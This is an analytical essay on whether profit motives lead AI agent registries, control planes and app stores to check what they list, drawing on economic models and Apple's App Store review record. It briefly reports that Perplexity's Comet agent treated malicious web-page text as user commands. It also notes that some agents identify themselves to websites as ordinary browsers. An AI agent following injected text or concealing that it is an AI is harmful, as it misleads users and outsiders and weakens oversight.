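# Can commercial incentives around AI agent registries supply meaningful safety oversight?

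## What agent registries do, who pays for them, and what counts as oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can find an unpaid invoice in a mailbox, check it against the accounts and pay it, while a chatbot might only answer a question about it. An agent registry is a catalog of agents, or of add-ons for agents, that records what they are and who is responsible for them. Some registry operators also check what they list, monitor agents while they run, or block them. Companies now run registries as businesses or as parts of larger ones, and some sell them as a safety measure. Whether registries work as a safety measure depends a good deal on what an operator earns by checking agents thoroughly and what it loses when it finds problems.

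Firms want a list of their agents, much as they keep lists of staff accounts and laptops, so that when something goes wrong they can find out which agent did it, whose it was and how to switch it off. An agent may hold passwords and act at night with nobody watching, and an employee can set one up without asking anyone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) cites a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents, from 1,993 companies, said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names data exposure, unauthorized actions and compliance failures among the risks.

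### Three kinds of registry

The simplest kind of agent registry is a public catalog where developers post tools and skills for anyone's agent to use. A skill is an installable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. ClawHub, the catalog for the open-source agent OpenClaw, holds skills. The MCP Registry lists tools, which are programs that agents connect to through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft are among the registry's backers, and it is free for publishers and users.

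Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, explain how the MCP Registry works. A developer submits a small file describing the program and logs in through GitHub, a site where programmers store code. To publish under a company's web domain, the developer must also prove control of that domain. The registry stores only the description. The code itself is in package registries such as npm and PyPI, from which programmers download ready-made software. The MCP Registry's operators do not scan the code and leave its security to the package registries.

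That arrangement provides less assurance than it seems to, because a tool can be listed in two registries without anyone at either having read its code. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that npm and PyPI accept contributions from almost anyone after light checks, whereas Apple reviews App Store submissions by hand. The MCP Registry's maintainers can delete an entry, but the apps people use keep their own copies of the list and refresh them from time to time. Deletion also doesn't stop a program that is already running on a user's machine.

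Companies that want to manage their own agents buy a control plane, which is central software for listing, permitting, watching and stopping them. The directory at its core can be quite simple. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the example that Singh and colleagues examine, gives each agent an identity, much as an employee has an account, and sets rules about what that identity may access. Microsoft runs the service (and sells a fuller control plane, Agent 365), the customer pays, and the customer's administrators make the decisions. They can list an agent, watch its use of the company's systems, refuse it access under set conditions and retire it. These controls have real force because an agent that cannot log in cannot read the company's files. But they cover only systems that rely on the directory, and a directory need not scan an agent's code or instructions.

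The third kind developed around payments. An online shop has to tell a legitimate agent from a fraudster's bot, and one way is to check a digital signature. The agent's developer publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which the agent uses to sign each request. The shop then checks the signature against the public key. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests this way. Card networks have become interested in keeping the list of public keys. Visa, which announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, earns its money from fees on card payments. A card network that keeps the list can vet an agent before approving it, watch its purchases, refuse a purchase, and remove the agent from the list, but it learns little about what the agent does when it isn't buying anything.

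### What an entry shows, and what it leaves out

A typical registry entry gives the agent's name, publisher and version, the network address where other software can reach it, and a description of what it does. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for agents that hand tasks to one another, the developer puts this information in an "Agent Card" and posts it on its own site, and nobody else has to vouch for it.

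Cryptography can make such a record harder to fake. Singh and colleagues describe the AGNTCY project's directory, which files every record under a fingerprint computed from its contents, so any alteration changes the fingerprint. Another design, NANDA, lets outside parties sign particular claims about an agent. These methods establish who made a claim and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was true. A dishonest publisher can still sign a false description, and how much an outsider's signature supports a claim depends on how well the outsider checked it.

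Pautsch and colleagues argue that the main gaps are evidence that an agent can do what its publisher says and a record of whether it is still active, deprecated or revoked. They add that revocations must be communicated quickly because agents may keep choosing and installing other agents without human involvement. Their prototype ties each piece of evidence to one version of the agent and keeps a log of status changes in which the operator can add entries but not erase them. A buyer could then at least see whether a test was run on an earlier version of the agent.

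Even a perfect registry entry would not show how an agent behaves once it is running, because that depends partly on what the agent reads. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, could treat malicious text on a page as a command from its user, a weakness known as prompt injection. A registry entry for Comet would have been the same whether the page was harmless or hostile. To catch the problem, someone has to test the agent on hostile pages beforehand or monitor it while it runs.

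### Five tests of oversight

A registry can prevent harm only if the harmful agent is in it, the operator's checks identify that agent, and somebody is able and willing to act on the result. Operators of real registries tend to meet these conditions unevenly.

Coverage means that the registry includes the agents that matter. A company whose control plane lists 200 approved agents lacks coverage if the agent deleting customer records runs unlisted under an employee's private account. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to which agents matter. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

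Detection means that the check works and its error rates are known. The most important figure is sensitivity, the share of problematic items that a check flags. An operator could estimate it by planting 100 malicious skills and counting how many its scanner catches. The operator would also need the false alarm rate, since a scanner could catch every malicious skill by flagging everything. Counts of scans completed or threats removed can't replace these figures because they leave out the threats that the scanner missed.

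Power to stop is the ability to halt an agent that is already running. A payment network that can refuse an agent's next purchase has some of this power, and a catalog operator that can only delete a listing has almost none. Agent makers do not always provide a way to stop their agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four that run autonomously, including products from IBM and HubSpot. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, and a manager will hesitate to do either.

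A checker is independent if it loses no income by reporting a problem. An operator that takes a commission on every sale loses income whenever it removes a popular agent. Few checkers are fully independent, so it is useful to know how much income a checker would lose by reporting a problem.

The remaining test is whether oversight covers harm to outsiders, people who have no contract with the operator. If a company's agent misleads a stranger by email, a control plane that tracks only leaks of the company's own data will not record the harm. Outsiders often cannot tell that an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 agents in the index, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six agents identified themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. The makers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers.

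Compliance theater means checks that produce badges, reports or dashboards without lowering the chance of harm. In practice, it means displaying a badge despite failing these tests. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a "verified publisher" mark may accurately show that the publisher controls a web domain, while buyers take it as a promise about the agent. A registry that checks little is not necessarily theater. The maintainers of the MCP Registry deliberately leave code scanning to others and award no badge for it.

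### How little buyers can check for themselves

Weak registries would matter less if buyers could judge agents on their own. The AI Agent Index is the best available measure of whether they can. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, were open to the public, and had either attracted wide public interest or come from a prominent developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents and correspondence with developers, and a second person reviewed every entry. They ran no experiments on the agents. Developers had four weeks to submit corrections; 23% replied in some form, and only four made substantive comments. The index covers information up to 31 December 2025.

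The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and documented such tests for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself. An agent is a model with tools and permissions, so a test of the model alone does not cover what happens once it has access to a mailbox, for example. Of the 240 entries in the eight safety fields, 135 were blank.

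Agents for business use had no information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products, and business agents are the ones a company is most likely to put in a control plane. Twenty-five of the 30 agents did have some documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, a type of audit report on how a service company protects data. Such a report may be sound on data protection but doesn't establish what the agent will do with the data. Safety results were rare, though a careful buyer would be interested in them as well as in compliance.

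Developers may have run tests even where a field is blank. They may keep the results private or share them with large customers under a confidentiality agreement, and some will have published more since the cutoff. The sample also leans toward well-known products. But the largest AI companies reported the most, so a typical small publisher in an open catalog probably doesn't disclose more. Most buyers therefore have to rely on someone else's claims about an agent. This creates a market for registries, but buyers who cannot assess an agent will also struggle to tell a good registry from a bad one.

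### Public standards

A binding public standard could settle some of this by specifying what operators must check. The main American effort, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), does not do this. Announced in February, it promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards. A commentary in the National Law Review takes this as a sign that NIST intends to coordinate rather than mandate. The centre in charge was called CAISI in February and had become CAISSI by 24 November, as shown in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

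Work on agent identity, which is closest to what a registry does, is at an early stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking what information an agent's identity should contain and how to revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo, who described the resulting demonstration project as "planned" in a talk on 10 November. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in NIST's blog series on agent identity, had appeared two weeks earlier. In August, the official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

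Other texts have no more force over registries. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a full technical design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, but as of late October it was one individual's draft with no formal status there. An April version, the IETF-hosted *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), has several registrars "compete to serve agents", which leaves open whether they would compete by being stricter or more lenient. The OCC's framework gives examiners considerations for judging how banks use agents, not a specification for registries. In Europe, Riley (2026) sees a gap around agents in the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, and calls for public, accountable registries to establish trust in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*. Riley heads an organization that runs a registry for services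 handling personal data, and so has a stake in the answer.

Voluntary standards can still become binding through contracts. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work may influence procurement requirements, companies' checks on their vendors and perhaps regulators' expectations. A large customer could refuse to buy from any registry that does not publish its error rates, even if no law requires it. Until customers make such demands or a legislature acts, each operator largely decides how thoroughly to check agents.

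## When a profit-seeking registry has reason to check what it lists

When a registry operator decides how thoroughly to check agents, it weighs the cost of checking against its own losses from a bad listing, which can be much smaller than the total harm. If a malicious skill empties a customer's bank account, the customer loses the money, while the operator might lose a few other customers and perhaps pay a settlement. The operator's loss share is the fraction of the harm that falls on it. Lawsuits, fines, refunds and lost business all raise that share.

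Researchers disagree about whether registry operators will have enough at stake to check what they list. Some expect buyers to pay for trust and operators to worry about their reputations. Others think buyers cannot judge how good a check is and too much of the harm falls on third parties. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose keeping the checking private but having governments set the goals and license the checkers.

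### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the skills submitted to a registry are harmful and that each does $50,000 of harm if the operator lists it. The average submission then carries $1,000 of expected harm. A thorough review costs $200 and catches 60% of harmful skills, while an automated scan costs $1 and catches 25%. Either check also wrongly refuses 5% of good skills, and the operator bears the full $100 loss from each. Since 98% of submissions are good, wrongful refusals cost the operator an average of $4.90 per submission.

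| Per submission | Cheap scan | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $1 | $200 |
| Good listings lost | $4.90 | $4.90 |
| Harm prevented | $250 | $600 |
| Net gain to society | about $244 | about $395 |
| Net gain to an operator with a 10% loss share | about $19 | about −$145 |

The thorough review is better for society. But an operator with a loss share of 10% saves itself only $60 when a review prevents $600 of harm, so it loses about $145 on each review. It gains about $19 on each scan, so it will choose the scan. It can then truthfully advertise that it scans every submission, even though three quarters of the harmful skills get through.

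If the loss share is *s*, the operator gains 600*s* − 204.90 from the review and 250*s* − 5.90 from the scan. The review starts to pay for itself at a loss share of about 34%, but the scan is still more profitable. The operator switches to the review only when the extra harm prevented, 350*s*, covers the extra $199 in cost, at a loss share of about 57%. A new law that raised the loss share from 10% to 40% would therefore not change the operator's choice.

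If the share of harmful submissions rose from 2% to 10%, the operator would prefer the thorough review at any loss share above about 11%. A malware campaign therefore gives an operator a much stronger reason to review skills, even if the law and its customers stay the same.

The example leaves out competition between registries, attackers who adapt, and buyers who choose between registries. A real operator may worry that slow reviews will send publishers to a rival, or hope that strict reviews will attract buyers. Attackers can run a cheap scanner on their own skill and rewrite it until it passes, so next month's catch rate may be lower than this month's. Buyers might pay more for the better check if they could tell the two apart, but if both earn the same badge, the operator that spends $200 cannot charge more than the one that spends $1.

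### What buyers would pay for

Suppose the buyers bear the other 90% of the harm and can see which check the operator uses. Moving from the scan to the review saves them $315 per submission, and the operator needs only $164 to be as well off as before. Any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off, and no regulator is needed.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues more broadly that companies have commercial reasons to build much of what agents need to work well and safely, including ways to identify them. People are more likely to use agents they can control, so developers have reason to build spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and undo functions. Websites want sales but not spam, so they have reason to tell useful agents from malicious ones. Chan also notes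 that Google and Microsoft stake much of their reputation on security, and that private companies championed encrypted web connections. The only gap that clearly requires a government, in Chan's view, is access to systems for verifying official IDs. Otherwise, Chan thinks governments should monitor what companies build and intervene if evidence of failure emerges.

Chan expects the market to do less about systemic risks, since people seldom choose a product for its effect on everyone else. For example, one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the inventory agents of several companies at once. In finance, the US securities regulator standardized circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices swing too far, only after the crash of 1987. Companies' interests can also differ from their users', as when a default spending limit is too high.

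Chan's argument seems strongest for features that users notice. Users will probably find out if their agent has no spending limit, but they may never learn whether anyone read the code of a skill that happened to be harmless. Chan suggests that demand for security rises after high-profile failures, so some people have to be harmed before it does.

An operator may also gain from strict standards when buyers pay it nothing. Hermalin (2016), in *Platform-Intermediated Trade with Uncertain Quality*, models a platform that earns its money from sellers. Suppose an improvement to an app would cost its developer $80 and bring in $100 of extra revenue. A developer who pays a 30% commission would keep only $70, and so won't make the improvement. The platform then loses its $30 commission, so it can profit from a minimum standard that requires the improvement, as long as the developer still makes enough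 overall to stay. In Hermalin's model, this is true even when buyers can judge quality for themselves. But the model has a single platform and no harm to outsiders, so it mainly shows why an operator would care about product quality, not about danger to third parties.

### How fees affect standards

An operator's interest in quality also depends on how it charges. *Platform Governance* (Teh, 2022) models a marketplace operator that sets fees and rules, such as how many sellers to admit and how good their products must be. The rules affect both the value *V* that a buyer gets from the marketplace and the markup *M* that sellers can add to their costs. Before fees, a seller with a cost of *c* per unit charges *c* + *M*. Buyers come if *V* minus the price is more than the trouble of visiting, so the number of buyers rises with product quality and falls with price.

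An operator that collects a fixed fee per transaction earns as much from a $5 sale as from a $50 one. It wants as many sales as possible, so it chooses the rules with the largest *V* − *M*. This works out well for society when the operator decides whom to admit. It admits all sellers, because more sellers mean more variety and lower markups.

Fixed fees give an operator a poor incentive when a rule that helps buyers also lets sellers charge more. Recommendations can have this effect, because buyers will pay extra for a product they learn suits them best. In one of Teh's numerical examples, the operator profits most when its product information is pure noise, while society would benefit most if the information were accurate 40% of the time. An agent registry with the same incentive might steer customers toward cheap agents over suitable ones.

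A percentage commission gives the operator a stake in prices. With a commission rate of *r* and *Q* sales, Teh writes the operator's profit as

profit ÷ *r* = *M* × *Q* + [*c* ÷ (1 − *r*)] × *Q*

The first term rises with sellers' profits and the second with the number of sales. When sellers' costs are low, as they are for software, the first term dominates, so the operator has reason to protect markups and may admit too few sellers. In an example with ten potential sellers and a 20% commission, the operator turns some away whenever the unit cost is below 4.6 in the model's units, although society would gain from having all ten.

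The same operator may also prefer lax quality standards. In this version of the model, buyers try sellers one at a time and cannot see how often each one's products are defective. When standards are low, a buyer who has found a working product tends to stick with it, even at a higher price, because the next seller's might not work. Higher standards mean the next seller's product probably works too, so buyers shop around and sellers have to keep prices down.

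Suppose, with invented numbers again, that strict standards lead to 1,000 sales at $10 and lax ones to 900 sales at $12. An operator taking a 30% commission would earn more under lax standards ($3,240 versus $3,000), while one charging a fixed fee of $3 per sale would earn more under strict standards ($3,000 versus $2,700). Teh's real-world example is Steam, a store for PC games that takes 30% of each sale and has reportedly been reluctant to adopt cheap measures that would raise average quality. This fits the theory, but a single case is weak evidence for it.

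The result also depends on the commission rate being fixed, perhaps by a legal cap or by bargaining. If the operator can choose the rate freely, it does best in Teh's model by setting strict standards and taking its profit through the rate. If it instead charges sellers a fee to list a product, it can collect their profits directly, so it still has reason to shield them from competition even when it sets the fee itself.

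Skills cost almost nothing to copy, so one would expect lax standards from a skill catalog that takes a fixed percentage of sales. An agent that runs on its seller's computers costs the seller money each time someone uses it, which shifts the catalog operator's interest toward the number of sales. A control plane sold by subscription resembles the case in which buyers pay to take part, so its operator also wants volume.

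However, low quality in Teh's model means a product that doesn't work, not one that steals passwords. Screening is also free in the main version of the model. When Teh adds a screening cost, the operator pays all of it but gets only part of the benefit, which gives it a reason to screen less under every kind of fee.

### Fees that discourage bad sellers

Fees can also affect how sellers behave once they are on a platform. Roger and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Platform Pricing Structure and Moral Hazard*, study sellers who can save money by cheating buyers, for instance by taking little care over an app's security. Buyers discover this only after the sale. The platform may exclude a seller caught cheating, so sellers who cheat risk losing future business. Transaction fees weaken this threat by making future business less valuable, and the platform cannot solve the problem with them alone. If it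 also charges for registration, it can lower its transaction fees so that sellers have more to lose from exclusion. With the right combination of fees, every participating seller behaves well.

Hermalin is less optimistic about flat fees. When sellers in Hermalin's model build reputations over time, charging them for access weakens their incentive to maintain quality, however patient they are. The two results may differ because Hermalin considers only an access fee, while Roger and Vasconcelos combine a registration fee with transaction fees. Neither result helps much against a publisher who plans to steal once and disappear, because that publisher loses nothing by being excluded.

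A non-refundable application fee could deter such a publisher, but only if combined with a check. Hua and Spier (2024) explain why in *Holding Platforms Liable*. Suppose that a safe publisher expects to earn $100 from a listing and a harmful one $150, and that the operator catches half of the harmful publishers after they have paid the fee. A harmful publisher then expects to earn only $75, so a $90 fee deters it and still leaves the safe publisher a $10 profit. Without the check, the harmful publisher expects to earn $150, and any fee high enough to deter it would also deter the safe one.

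### Making the operator liable

Changing who bears the harm in the worked example shows a reason to expect the market to fail. Suppose the operator's loss share stays at 10%, but 60% of the harm falls on outsiders, such as strangers whom a hijacked agent defrauds, and only 30% on buyers. The better check is now worth $105 to buyers, but the operator still needs $164, so they won't make a deal even if buyers know exactly what they would be getting. The harm to outsiders is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to the transaction.

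Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that economics does not justify broadly shielding platforms from lawsuits, because they can profit from bad actors and can use automated monitoring to stop them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on agent skills, found that skill platforms rarely have clear ways to assign responsibility when a third party's skill causes harm, or credible certification that rewards reliability.

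Hua and Spier's model shows what liability would change. The platform in the model hosts safe and harmful firms, charges them for each interaction with a user, and can pay to audit them. In the main version, users cannot refuse the interaction, much as people cannot choose whether to see a fraudulent advertisement. The analysis is the same if the victims are outsiders rather than users.

Suppose an interaction is worth $10 to a safe publisher and $15 to a harmful one. It causes $100 of harm 5% of the time with a safe publisher and 25% of the time with a harmful one. A harmful publisher therefore does $25 of expected harm for a benefit of $15, and society would be better off without it. If publishers never pay for the harm they do, the platform cannot price out the harmful ones without losing the safe ones first. If courts can make publishers pay more than $25 of each $100 of harm, the platform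 can set a price high enough to drive out only the harmful ones.

Many publishers are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay damages or that nobody can make them pay. When publishers are judgment-proof, a platform with no liability of its own does no auditing in the model. It collects the same $10 from a harmful publisher as from a safe one, so it has no reason to spend money telling them apart.

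In this example, the best rule makes the platform pay 80% of the harm. The platform collects $10 from a harmful publisher and expects to pay $20 in damages, so it loses $10, the same amount society loses. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would lose $15 and audit too much, because it would ignore the $5 that the harmful publisher keeps. The model counts that $5 as a benefit to society. That is hard to defend when the publisher is a thief, and leaving out the $5 would justify more liability.

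Liability matters less when users can refuse to buy. If they can see how hard the platform checks and also take all of the harm into account, the platform already has enough reason to check, and liability can even make it check too much. But users won't demand enough safety if some of the harm falls on outsiders. And if they can't see the checking, the platform can check less without losing sales, so liability is useful even when users bear all of the harm and know it.

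Both conditions look doubtful for agent registries. The AI Agent Index showed that buyers can rarely learn whether an outsider has tested an agent, so they probably won't know how carefully a registry checked it either. False alarms also discourage checking, because an operator loses revenue whenever it refuses a safe publisher. Hua and Spier find that this strengthens the case for liability, though competition between platforms can reduce how much liability is needed.

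Making a platform liable for what it lists can hurt honest sellers. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, study a marketplace where imitators infringe on brand owners' rights. Forcing the platform to screen out more imitators protects brand owners, but the platform may respond by raising its commission, and a large enough increase will lead brand owners to develop fewer products. A liable agent registry might similarly charge developers of good agents more to cover the cost of screening out bad ones.

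Registry operators are unlikely to accept liability voluntarily. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a platform that accepts no liability when it has the choice, because doing so would reduce sellers' own investment in safety. In that model, mandatory liability can help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help when the platform faces competition. It also encourages the platform to screen sellers who could not pay damages themselves.

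Another approach is to make it easier to collect damages from whoever is behind an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and humans own. It would hold property in its own name and disclose its owners, and it could be sued. If such entities held enough property to pay for the harm they caused, registries would need less liability of their own.

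### Licensed private checkers

A government that doesn't want to leave checking to the market or do all of it itself could create what Hadfield and Clark call a regulatory market. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose among them and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that misses the government's target can lose its license, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

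Hadfield and Clark do not design a scheme for agent registries, but a government could require companies to list certain agents with a licensed registry, then test the registries by secretly submitting malicious skills. The operator in the worked example would then have reason to choose the thorough review even with a loss share below 57%, because it would lose its license, and with it the business, if the cheap scan missed too many of the planted skills.

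One attraction is that elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark object to leaving that decision to industry standards bodies, whose members mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to set objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but leaves the technical details to the company. A Chinese standard for generative AI is much more concrete. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A registry standard could specify a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false alarm rate in the same way, though Hadfield and Clark note that the Chinese standard's effects on quality and cost are still unknown.

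Their proposal is also an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the company being checked chooses and pays its checker. They acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat on the government's goals, and that only a credible threat to revoke licenses would prevent this. They give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were free from both liability for their errors and formal government oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator lacked the money to supervise the company's safety work properly. Competition could fail as well if an industry has only two or three companies for the regulators to serve. (Clark works at Anthropic, which makes agents and could find itself on the regulated side.)

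Hadfield and Clark think that governments would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. That seems right where outcomes are easy to measure. Car accidents are common enough that accident figures would soon reveal a bad regulator, but a careless registry could go years without a disaster. Planted skills would expose some of that carelessness, but only for the kinds of attack that government testers had thought of.

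## App stores: review by a gatekeeper that takes a commission

Apple has reviewed other companies' software for profit since it opened the App Store in 2008. It keeps 30% of what users pay for apps and for digital goods inside them, or 15% from developers who make less than $1 million a year. Most apps are free and bring in no commission, and in 2017 games supplied about three quarters of the store's revenue. Among older businesses, the App Store is probably the closest to a skill catalog funded by a percentage of sales. A lawsuit has also made many of its internal workings public.

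### From submission to removal

Developers must send Apple the finished app and every new version of it. Apple first uses software to check for malware and rule violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). A member of the review team then looks at every app, according to Apple's *Maintaining a safe App Store experience*. The reviewer compares the app with its description and considers whether it needs the permissions it requests. A tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access might fail. Software is poor at this kind of judgment, which matters because much of the malware on phones gets there disguised as something else. Cases that raise new or complex issues go to a board of executives.

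A developer whose app fails review can change it and resubmit, or appeal. Trystan Kosmynka, Apple's head of app review, testified in 2021 that developers appealed less than 1% of rejections, according to AppleInsider. Resubmitting is more common. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 387,087 submissions that won approval after a rejection.

Once an app is in the store, Apple relies partly on user reports, which it describes as another way to detect apps that hid their behavior from the reviewer. It removes dangerous apps immediately and can warn people who downloaded them. Developers seldom get a removal reversed. In 2025, Apple received 26,305 appeals and restored 423 apps. Apple says most of the appealed removals involved fraud or illegality.

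Apple has much better coverage and more power to stop harm than the operator of an open agent catalog. In most countries, iPhone owners can normally install only apps that Apple has reviewed. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company blocked 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or launch apps from illicit sources.

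### Twelve minutes per app

Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps. Documents from the 2021 trial showed that Apple had about 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week, MacRumors reported. That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or at most 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week. Reviewers have described daily quotas of 50 to 100 apps, which would leave five to ten minutes each. iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers* reports that the last app Kosmynka had personally reviewed took five minutes. Some submissions need less attention, since 60% of reviews were of updates, according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*.

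Until then, Apple's staffing had kept pace with submissions. Fortune (2009) reported that Apple had 40 reviewers for 8,500 submissions a week, with at least two people looking at each app. That is also about 11 minutes of staff time per submission. But in 2025 developers submitted about 175,000 apps and updates a week, a surge that Apple attributes to AI programming tools. Apple's annual figures don't give the number of reviewers. If there were still 500, they would have about seven minutes per submission, though Apple says AI now helps them spot suspicious patterns and changes.

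Some of Apple's fraud specialists thought the review was too shallow. Epic Games (2021) quoted them in the findings of fact it asked the court to adopt. They compared reviewers to airport security staff under pressure to keep people moving, and believed Apple judged the review team by how many apps it processed rather than by which exotic attacks it could detect. According to another internal document, the team's guiding principle was to review apps, not test them. An Apple employee said testing would mean exercising most of an app's functions under different conditions and trying to make it fail. Epic picked these passages to win a case, so they are better evidence of what some insiders believed than of how often review failed.

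The same filing describes a 2017 internal case study of an app that charged $99.99 a week for nonexistent virus scans. Reviewers rejected it twice, then approved it because they did not know about the earlier rejections. A record of past rejections would have helped here, but more time per app might not have.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought the overall error rate was relatively small. The evidence included testimony from Philip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, that it was around 15% in 2015. At the 2021 workload, that rate would mean 15,000 wrong decisions a week. Approving a fake banking app is a much more serious error than rejecting a harmless calculator, but the ruling didn't break down the errors by type, so the figure is hard to interpret.

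Kosmynka cited the low number of appeals as a sign that mistakes were rare. But appeals can only reveal apps that Apple wrongly rejected, and they miss many of those because a developer may find it quicker to change the app than to argue. They don't reveal scams that Apple wrongly approved, because the developers of those apps have no reason to appeal.

### Two million rejections and an unknown number of misses

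Apple rejected more than 2 million (23%) of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed in 2025 and closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud. The $2.2 billion in Apple's headline is the value of suspicious payments it stopped, many involving stolen credit cards, not an estimate of what bad apps would have taken from users.

Most of the rejections probably had little to do with danger. About 1.35 million submissions broke Apple's "performance" rules, which cover matters such as crashes and unfinished features, while only 151,159 broke its "safety" rules. These categories are rough, because a submission can fail on several grounds and some serious problems appear under other headings. Apple also counts 443,000 submissions with privacy violations, 371,000 that were spam, copies or misleading, and 22,000 with hidden features.

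Even an exact count of the harmful apps Apple refused would not show how many it missed. Suppose one store receives 1,000 harmful apps and refuses 900, while another receives 10,000 and refuses 5,000. The second store can advertise more than five times as many refusals, but it has let in 5,000 harmful apps and the first store only 100. Comparing the stores requires knowing each one's sensitivity, the share of harmful apps it refuses. The judge made a similar point that the rejection rates both sides cited did not measure the error rate.

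Apple may not have known what share of malicious apps its review caught. Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, testified that malware was a bigger problem on Macs than on iPhones, but acknowledged that Apple had tools to collect malware data only on Macs. The judge gave the comparison little weight.

Removals at least show that some bad apps got into the store. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025, about 4% of the 2.17 million in the store. This 4% is not a miss rate, because some of the apps may have been in the store for years, some were harmless when Apple reviewed them, and some may have been removed because Apple closed the developer's account. The figure for 2024 was about 37,000, according to Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025). The increase could reflect more fraud, better detection or one large purge.

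Outsiders have worked with much smaller samples. MacRumors' *Study Finds Up to 2% of Top 1,000 Paid Apps* (2021) reports that the Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-grossing apps on a single day and judged almost 2% to be scams. One charged $5 a week to read QR codes, which the iPhone's camera already does for free. Several others sold security software that people did not need.

More recent cases involve outright theft. In April 2026 a fake version of Ledger Live, an app for managing cryptocurrency, passed Apple's review. Unlike the real app, it asked users for their seed phrase, the list of words that gives full control of a wallet. At least 50 people lost money between 7 and 13 April, three of them about $2 million or more each, according to 9to5Mac. iDrop News' *Apple’s App Store Is Having a Bad Week* reports that the app spent two weeks on the Mac App Store. The security company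 Kaspersky also found 26 imitation wallets in Apple's Chinese store, according to Particle.news' *Apple Pulls 26 Fake Crypto-Wallet Apps After Kaspersky Flags ‘FakeWallet’ Scheme*.

None of these counts gives a rate for the whole store. Successful scams make it onto the list of top-grossing apps, so they are probably more common there than elsewhere in the store, and Kaspersky was tracing a single campaign. The counts do show that apps fairly obviously designed to deceive can pass both the automated checks and a human reviewer.

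### Whether the commission gets in the way

Apple earns money from apps that deceive users. The research firm Appfigures estimated that the scams the Post identified had taken in $48 million during their time in the store. At the full 30% commission, Apple's share would be $14.4 million before any refunds.

That is very little for Apple, equal to the revenue from 14,400 phones at $1,000 each. Its internal surveys found that security and privacy were important to at least half of iPhone buyers in most countries, and Steve Jobs said the store's purpose was to add value to the iPhone. Apple's phone business is larger than its commission business and suffers if people stop trusting the store, which gives Apple a reason to be strict even though a fixed percentage commission can favor lax standards in theory. An agent catalog that earns only commissions would not have that reason.

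Scams that survived on the top-grossing list, where the commissions are largest, are harder to explain. The list is public, and one reviewer spending 12 minutes per app could check all 1,000 in five weeks. *How a Little-Known iPhone App Earns $80,000 Per Month* (Reisinger, 2017) reports that the developer Johnny Lin did something similar in 2017 and found an obscure app, "Mobile protection :Clean & Security VPN", that was making about $80,000 a month. Epic's filing mentions a fake sequel to the game Minecraft that sold for $6.99 and reached the top five paid apps in the US. Apple removed it, but three months later another fake was second on a British chart.

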